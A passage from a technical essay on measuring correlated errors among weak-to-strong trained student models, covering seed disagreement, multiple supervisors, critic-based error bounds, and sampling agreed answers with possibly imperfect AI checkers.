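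To separate all three causes, one could train students in three ways and test them on the same questions:

| Base model | Labels | Error from labels | Error from pretraining | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak supervisor's | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A | Correct | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| B | Weak supervisor's | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Each of the last three columns shows the pattern of answers that one cause should produce on its own. Distinguishing these patterns from chance would require several students in each row. The patterns would also be harder to tell apart if base models A and B had similar pretraining data, because a mistake from that data would look like a hard question.

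### Measurements from 2026

More recent measurements also find correlated errors, but the cause is often unclear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some of this correlation would occur even if the models had nothing in common. If an event with a 10 percent chance happens, every good forecaster will have given it a low probability, so their errors will all be in the same direction.

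Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often a larger group of 67 models from 21 providers all got the same question wrong. This appeared to happen on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. In September 2026, an update to *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), a web page about the same work, corrected the figure to zero because 16 of the 17 cases were grading defects and the other was a cut-off answer.

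Grading errors of this kind look like mistakes that all the models share, so anyone measuring shared error should check the answer key on the questions that every model seems to miss. The corrected result is encouraging for combining different models on these problems, but it is weak evidence about copies of one model, because only one of the 67 models, which come from many developers, has to be right.

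Chen also proves that the average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all of them are wrong. For example, divide a set of two-answer questions into four equal groups and give them to three students:

- In the first case, all three are right on one group, and a different pair of students is wrong on each of the other groups.
- In the second case, all three are wrong on one group, and a different single student is wrong on each of the other groups.

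In both cases, each student is wrong on half of the questions, and each pair of students disagrees on half. In the first case, the three students are never all wrong on the same question, but in the second they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions. Comparing all three students' answers at once would not distinguish the cases, because the students give the same answers in both and only the answer key is reversed.

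## Ways to expose errors that all the students share

Finding a mistake that every student makes requires comparing the students with something that doesn't make it. This could be a student of another supervisor, a model trained to disagree with the students, or a correct answer. The first two don't require correct answers to the held-out questions, but each reveals a shared mistake only under certain conditions.

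### New questions for the same supervisor

The simplest way to vary the labels is to have one supervisor label a different set of questions for each student. If the supervisor errs at random, each student is trained on different wrong labels, so the students are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Training students on separate data doesn't help expose systematic errors in the weak labels. A supervisor that marks every film review containing "not" as negative will do so in every set, so two students trained on separate sets of 10,000 reviews can both learn the rule.

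### Supervisors with different errors

A second supervisor can reveal a mistake if it correctly answers some of the questions that the first one gets wrong. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained five supervisors, each from a different pretrained model of about 1 billion parameters, to judge whether a proposed answer to a science exam question was correct. Their accuracy ranged from 68.5 to 73.1 percent, and two of them typically agreed on about 75 percent of the questions.

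Supervisors with these accuracies and independent errors would have agreed on only about 59 percent of examples, well below the 75 percent agreement that Cui and colleagues consider low. Two supervisors were both wrong on about 16.3 percent of examples, which is their average error of 28.8 percent minus half their 25 percent disagreement. When one supervisor was wrong, another was therefore also wrong about 57 percent of the time.

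Suppose students inherit mistakes with a similar overlap. All students of one supervisor get the same 12 of 100 questions wrong, and all students of another also get 12 wrong, including 7 that the first group gets wrong. Students within each group never disagree, but a student from the first group and one from the second disagree on 10 questions, which shows that their average error is at least 5 percent. This comparison doesn't reveal the 7 mistakes that both groups make. Some of these may come from the students' pretraining or from misleading questions, and even a very different supervisor might not reveal those.

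Estimating the hidden part by assuming that the supervisors err independently gives too low a figure. If they all have the same error $e$, they disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of the questions. Setting this to 25 percent gives an error of 14.6 percent, about half the true figure. This is also the lower bound that Madani and colleagues derived for copies of one model, so assuming independence means using the lowest possible error as the estimate. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) reports a similar problem in weak-to-strong training, where existing estimates of the share of wrong labels were far from the observed share because the methods assume that models or examples are independent.

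A more recent approach models the dependence between judges. Balasubramanian's *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* describes three AI judges, two of which tend to agree when the correct label is 0 and disagree when it is 1. Whether those two agree is therefore evidence about the label, which a majority vote ignores. Such a model can also avoid counting the same evidence twice. But if every judge makes the same mistake, their votes look the same as if they were all correct.

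### Combining the supervisors' labels

Most work with several supervisors is meant to improve the student rather than estimate its error. Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on each supervisor's labels separately and then on all of them together. Their Bayesian method trains the student to predict the distribution of the supervisors' labels instead of fitting each label separately. The table gives the students' accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

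| Labels from | Ordinary loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single supervisor, worst student | 77.5% | 79.3% |
| Single supervisor, best student | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Five supervisors, losses averaged | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian method | 83.1% | 86.6% |

A model trained on correct labels reached 89.8 percent. Using five supervisors with the ordinary loss worked no better than using the best one alone, although a user without correct answers wouldn't know which supervisor was best. The Bayesian method recovered a further 2.3 points with the confidence loss.

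*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2026) deliberately makes the supervisors different. Each new supervisor is trained mainly on the parts of the training answers that earlier ones got wrong, and the student learns from the supervisors' weighted combination. This raised the student's accuracy on hard questions from 45.4 to 46.7 percent in science and from 83.3 to 85.7 percent on qualitative relationships. The method needs correct answers to easy questions to find the earlier supervisors' mistakes, so it can't target mistakes that occur only on hard questions.

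Other methods estimate which supervisors are more reliable. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students often do worse than their supervisors when the data change. Their method learns a weight for each supervisor while training the student. It gave more accurate supervisors higher weights and outperformed the alternatives by over 30 percent on unfamiliar data.

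Liu and Alahi use specialized supervisors for image recognition. They first train the student on a generalist's labels, then assign each image to the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current one. This improved on a single supervisor by over 15 percent. But if the student has already learned a mistake from the generalist, the procedure is more likely to choose a specialist that repeats it.

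All these methods may reduce the number of shared mistakes. But students trained on the same combined labels can still share the mistakes that remain, and their agreement is no easier to interpret than before. Training separate students for each supervisor is a better way to estimate error. Cui and colleagues' experiment already contains suitable groups, with three seeds for each of five supervisors. If students of different supervisors disagree much more often than students of the same one, the extra disagreement comes from the labels.

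### Training a critic

One can train a second model to differ from the first as much as possible, rather than rely on two models happening to differ. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses such a model, called a critic, to bound a classifier's error on new data. The method does not require calibrated vote shares or more than one copy of the classifier.

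For a classifier $h$ and another model $c$, the disagreement discrepancy is how much more often they differ on new data than on familiar data:

$$\Delta(h,c) = P_{\text{new}}[h(x) \neq c(x)] - P_{\text{familiar}}[h(x) \neq c(x)].$$

A classifier's error is its disagreement with the correct answers $y$, so

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h) = \text{error}_{\text{familiar}}(h) + \Delta(h,y).$$

The last term is unknown because it involves correct answers to the new questions. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train the critic to make $\Delta(h,c)$ as large as they can, and assume that the result is at least as large as $\Delta(h,y)$. The idea is that nobody chose the correct answers to make this particular classifier fail, so a critic trained for that purpose should produce a larger drop in accuracy than really occurs. Under this assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

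$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h) \leq \widehat{\text{error}}_{\text{familiar}}(h) + \hat\Delta(h,c) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_f + 4n_n)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_f\,n_n}}.$$

The hats mark rates measured on samples of $n_f$ familiar and $n_n$ new questions. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5 percent of the familiar questions, and the critic differs from it on 2 percent of the familiar ones and 30 percent of the new ones. The first two terms give $5 + 28 = 33$ percent. With 5,000 questions of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term adds 4.8 points, for a bound of about 38 percent.

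The critic is a linear function of the classifier's internal features or of its output scores. On familiar questions, the usual classification loss rewards it for giving the classifier's answer. On new questions, the loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{z_a - \bar z}\big),$$

where $z_a$ is the critic's score for the classifier's answer and $\bar z$ is the average of its scores for the other answers. The loss is small when the critic rates the classifier's answer well below the alternatives. Neither part uses a correct label, because the critic only has to match or contradict the classifier.

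Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with many kinds of new data. The middle column below shows how often the true error was no higher than the predicted error, and the last column shows the average gap between the two. The confidence-threshold method is the one compared with ALine-D earlier.

| Method | True error within prediction | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 points |
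| Confidence threshold | 29% | 6.7 points |
| Critic on output scores | 99% | 14.9 points |
| Critic on output scores, last term dropped | 76% | 8.9 points |
| Critic on internal features | 100% | 28.1 points |

The two confidence methods came closer on average but usually underestimated the error. The critic almost never underestimated it but often overestimated it by a lot. These figures exclude classifiers trained to give familiar and new data similar features. That training limits how much a critic can disagree with the classifier, and for such classifiers the bound based on output scores held only 75 percent of the time.

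Two later papers disagree somewhat about how the critic should treat questions that are common in both the familiar and the new data, where the objective rewards both agreement and disagreement. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) argue that rewarding both makes the critic too pessimistic. They reduce the reward for disagreeing on these questions and obtain tighter bounds that remain reliable in their tests.

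Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that both earlier losses can miss the largest discrepancy, which would make the bound too low. Their proof for Rosenfeld and Garg's loss applies only when there are more than two possible answers. With ten, for example, that loss favors agreement on a question that is 60 percent as common in the familiar data as in the new data, though disagreeing would increase the discrepancy. Marchant and colleagues found a larger discrepancy with their replacement loss in almost 80 percent of the scenarios they tested.

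On two-answer tasks, a linear critic built on only the two output scores can do little besides move the threshold between "yes" and "no". It can disagree with the student where the student is unsure, but it can't disagree with a confident mistake without also disagreeing with other confident answers. Covering confident mistakes would require using the internal features, which gave much looser bounds.

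### The critic when all labels are weak

A critic has an advantage over seed disagreement because it can contradict a student even where all the students agree. But the bound starts from the student's error on familiar questions, and measuring that error requires correct answers.

If a user substitutes the supervisor's answers, the bound limits how often the student differs from the supervisor on new questions, not how often it is wrong. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the students differed from the supervisor on 7 percent and were wrong on 19 percent. If the familiar and new questions come from the same source, any fixed critic differs from the student equally often on both, apart from sampling error, so the discrepancy is about zero and the bound is about 7 percent plus the sampling term. With enough questions, the bound would be far below the true error of 19 percent.

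Mishra and Liu's general version of the bound allows the familiar and new data to follow different labeling rules. It adds the missing term, $\lambda$, which is the smallest combined error that any available model could have on the two. We can treat the supervisor's answers as the rule for the familiar data and the correct answers as the rule for the new data. When both sets of questions come from the same source, $\lambda$ can't be smaller than the supervisor's error rate, because a model must contradict one of the rules wherever they differ. In the example that rate is 20 percent, which raises the bound to $7 + 0 + 20 = 27$ percent. This bound is valid, but adding the supervisor's error to the student's disagreement with the supervisor gives the same limit without a critic.

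Weak labels alone are therefore not enough. The method is more promising when people can answer easy questions correctly and want to bound the student's error on hard ones. The easy questions would serve as the familiar data, and the student could still be trained on weak labels. But the bound is loose if there are too few correct answers. With 500 easy questions and 5,000 hard ones, the sampling term alone adds 13.7 points at $\delta = 0.01$. Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments used classifiers trained on correct labels for the familiar data, so they don't show whether a critic would expose mistakes that a student learned from a weak supervisor.

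### Checking answers on which the students agree

The most direct way to expose shared errors is to obtain correct answers to a random sample of the questions on which the students agree. Medical researchers faced a similar problem when they compared a new diagnostic test with an imperfect reference test. They often used a third, better test only on the specimens where the first two disagreed. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) explain in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that this always makes the new test look better than it did before, and that it can't find specimens that both tests got wrong. They recommend also retesting some specimens on which the tests agreed.

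The same reasoning applies to students. Suppose two students disagree on 8 percent of a large set of questions and agree on 92 percent. A user checks 200 randomly chosen questions from the second group and finds that the students are wrong on 24, or 12 percent. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 percentage points. A rough 95 percent interval runs from 7.5 to 16.5 percent, so a shared error rate near zero is very unlikely.

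To estimate the total error of one student, the user also needs its error rate on the disputed questions. Let $D$ be the share of disputed questions, $a$ the error rate among the $n_a$ agreed answers checked, and $b$ the student's error rate among the $n_b$ disputed answers checked. Then

$$\hat e = (1-D)\,a + D\,b, \qquad \text{SE}^2 \approx (1-D)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_a} + D^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{n_b}.$$

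If the student is wrong on 30 of 50 disputed questions, the estimate is $0.92 \times 0.12 + 0.08 \times 0.6$, or 15.8 percent, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Using the rate of disagreement between seeds as the error rate would have given 8 percent. If there are only two possible answers and the user wants the average error of both students, the user doesn't need to check disputed questions, because exactly one student is wrong on each.

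Checking 250 questions chosen at random from the whole set would have given a standard error of 2.3 points, so sampling the two groups separately hardly helps here. Most of the uncertainty is about the answers the students agree on, and their agreement does little to show which of those are wrong. Kirsch and Gal's objection therefore still applies, because the estimate depends almost entirely on knowing the correct answers to the checked questions.

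Sampling the groups separately saves more checks when their error rates are very different. If students disagreed on 20 percent of the questions and were wrong on only 1 percent of the rest, dividing 250 checks well between the two groups would reduce the standard error from about 2.0 to 1.1 percentage points. Hawkins and colleagues give a made-up example in which 800 retests, divided equally among four combinations of test results, produce an estimate as precise as about 1,450 retests would without grouping.

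Even a sample with no mistakes puts an upper bound on the shared error rate. If all 200 agreed answers in the sample are correct, the rate is below about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. A shared mistake that affects 2 percent of the agreed answers has a 98 percent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of this size, but one that affects 0.5 percent has only a 63 percent chance.

A user with students trained on several supervisors' labels could split the agreed questions into those on which another supervisor's students also agree and those on which they don't. The second group probably contains more mistakes, so checking more of it would help find them. Estimating the total error would still require a random sample from each group, weighted by group size.

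### When the checker makes the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the checker is right. Suppose the checker shares three quarters of the students' mistakes on the agreed answers but judges the disputed answers correctly. The user will then find only 3 percent of the agreed answers wrong, instead of 12 percent, and the estimated total error will fall from 15.8 to 7.6 percent. This is close to the 8 percent from seed disagreement, so two estimates wrong for the same reason would seem to confirm each other. Checking more answers would only make the wrong estimate more precise. In the extreme case, a user who uses the supervisor as the checker will never find a mistake that the students copied from it.

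AI checkers may miss many mistakes. In tests reported in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by AICET at the National University of Singapore, AI judges accepted over 96 percent of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25 percent of wrong ones. A majority vote among several judges helped only slightly, so AICET proposed letting a minority of judges veto an output. A veto can help only if at least a few judges catch the mistake. Using a different model as the checker offers limited protection, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often give the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

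If the checker's own error rates are known, one can correct for them. Let $\beta$ be the share of wrong answers that it flags, $\alpha$ the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake, and $f$ the share of all checked answers that it flags. The true share of wrong answers is

$$w = \frac{f - \alpha}{\beta - \alpha}.$$

A checker with $\beta = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.04$ would perform roughly like those judges. If 12 percent of the agreed answers are wrong, it flags about 6.5 percent of all agreed answers, and the formula recovers the 12 percent. But dividing by $\beta - \alpha = 0.21$ multiplies the standard error by almost five, to 8.3 percentage points for a sample of 200.

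The correction also requires $\beta$ to be right for the mistakes that the students share. If the checker catches only 10 percent of these, it flags 4.7 percent of the answers, and a user who still assumes it catches 25 percent will estimate that 3.4 percent are wrong. To avoid this, the user would have to measure the checker's performance on known mistakes of the same kind, or check answers in a way that doesn't depend on a similar model, such as running the code that a student wrote.
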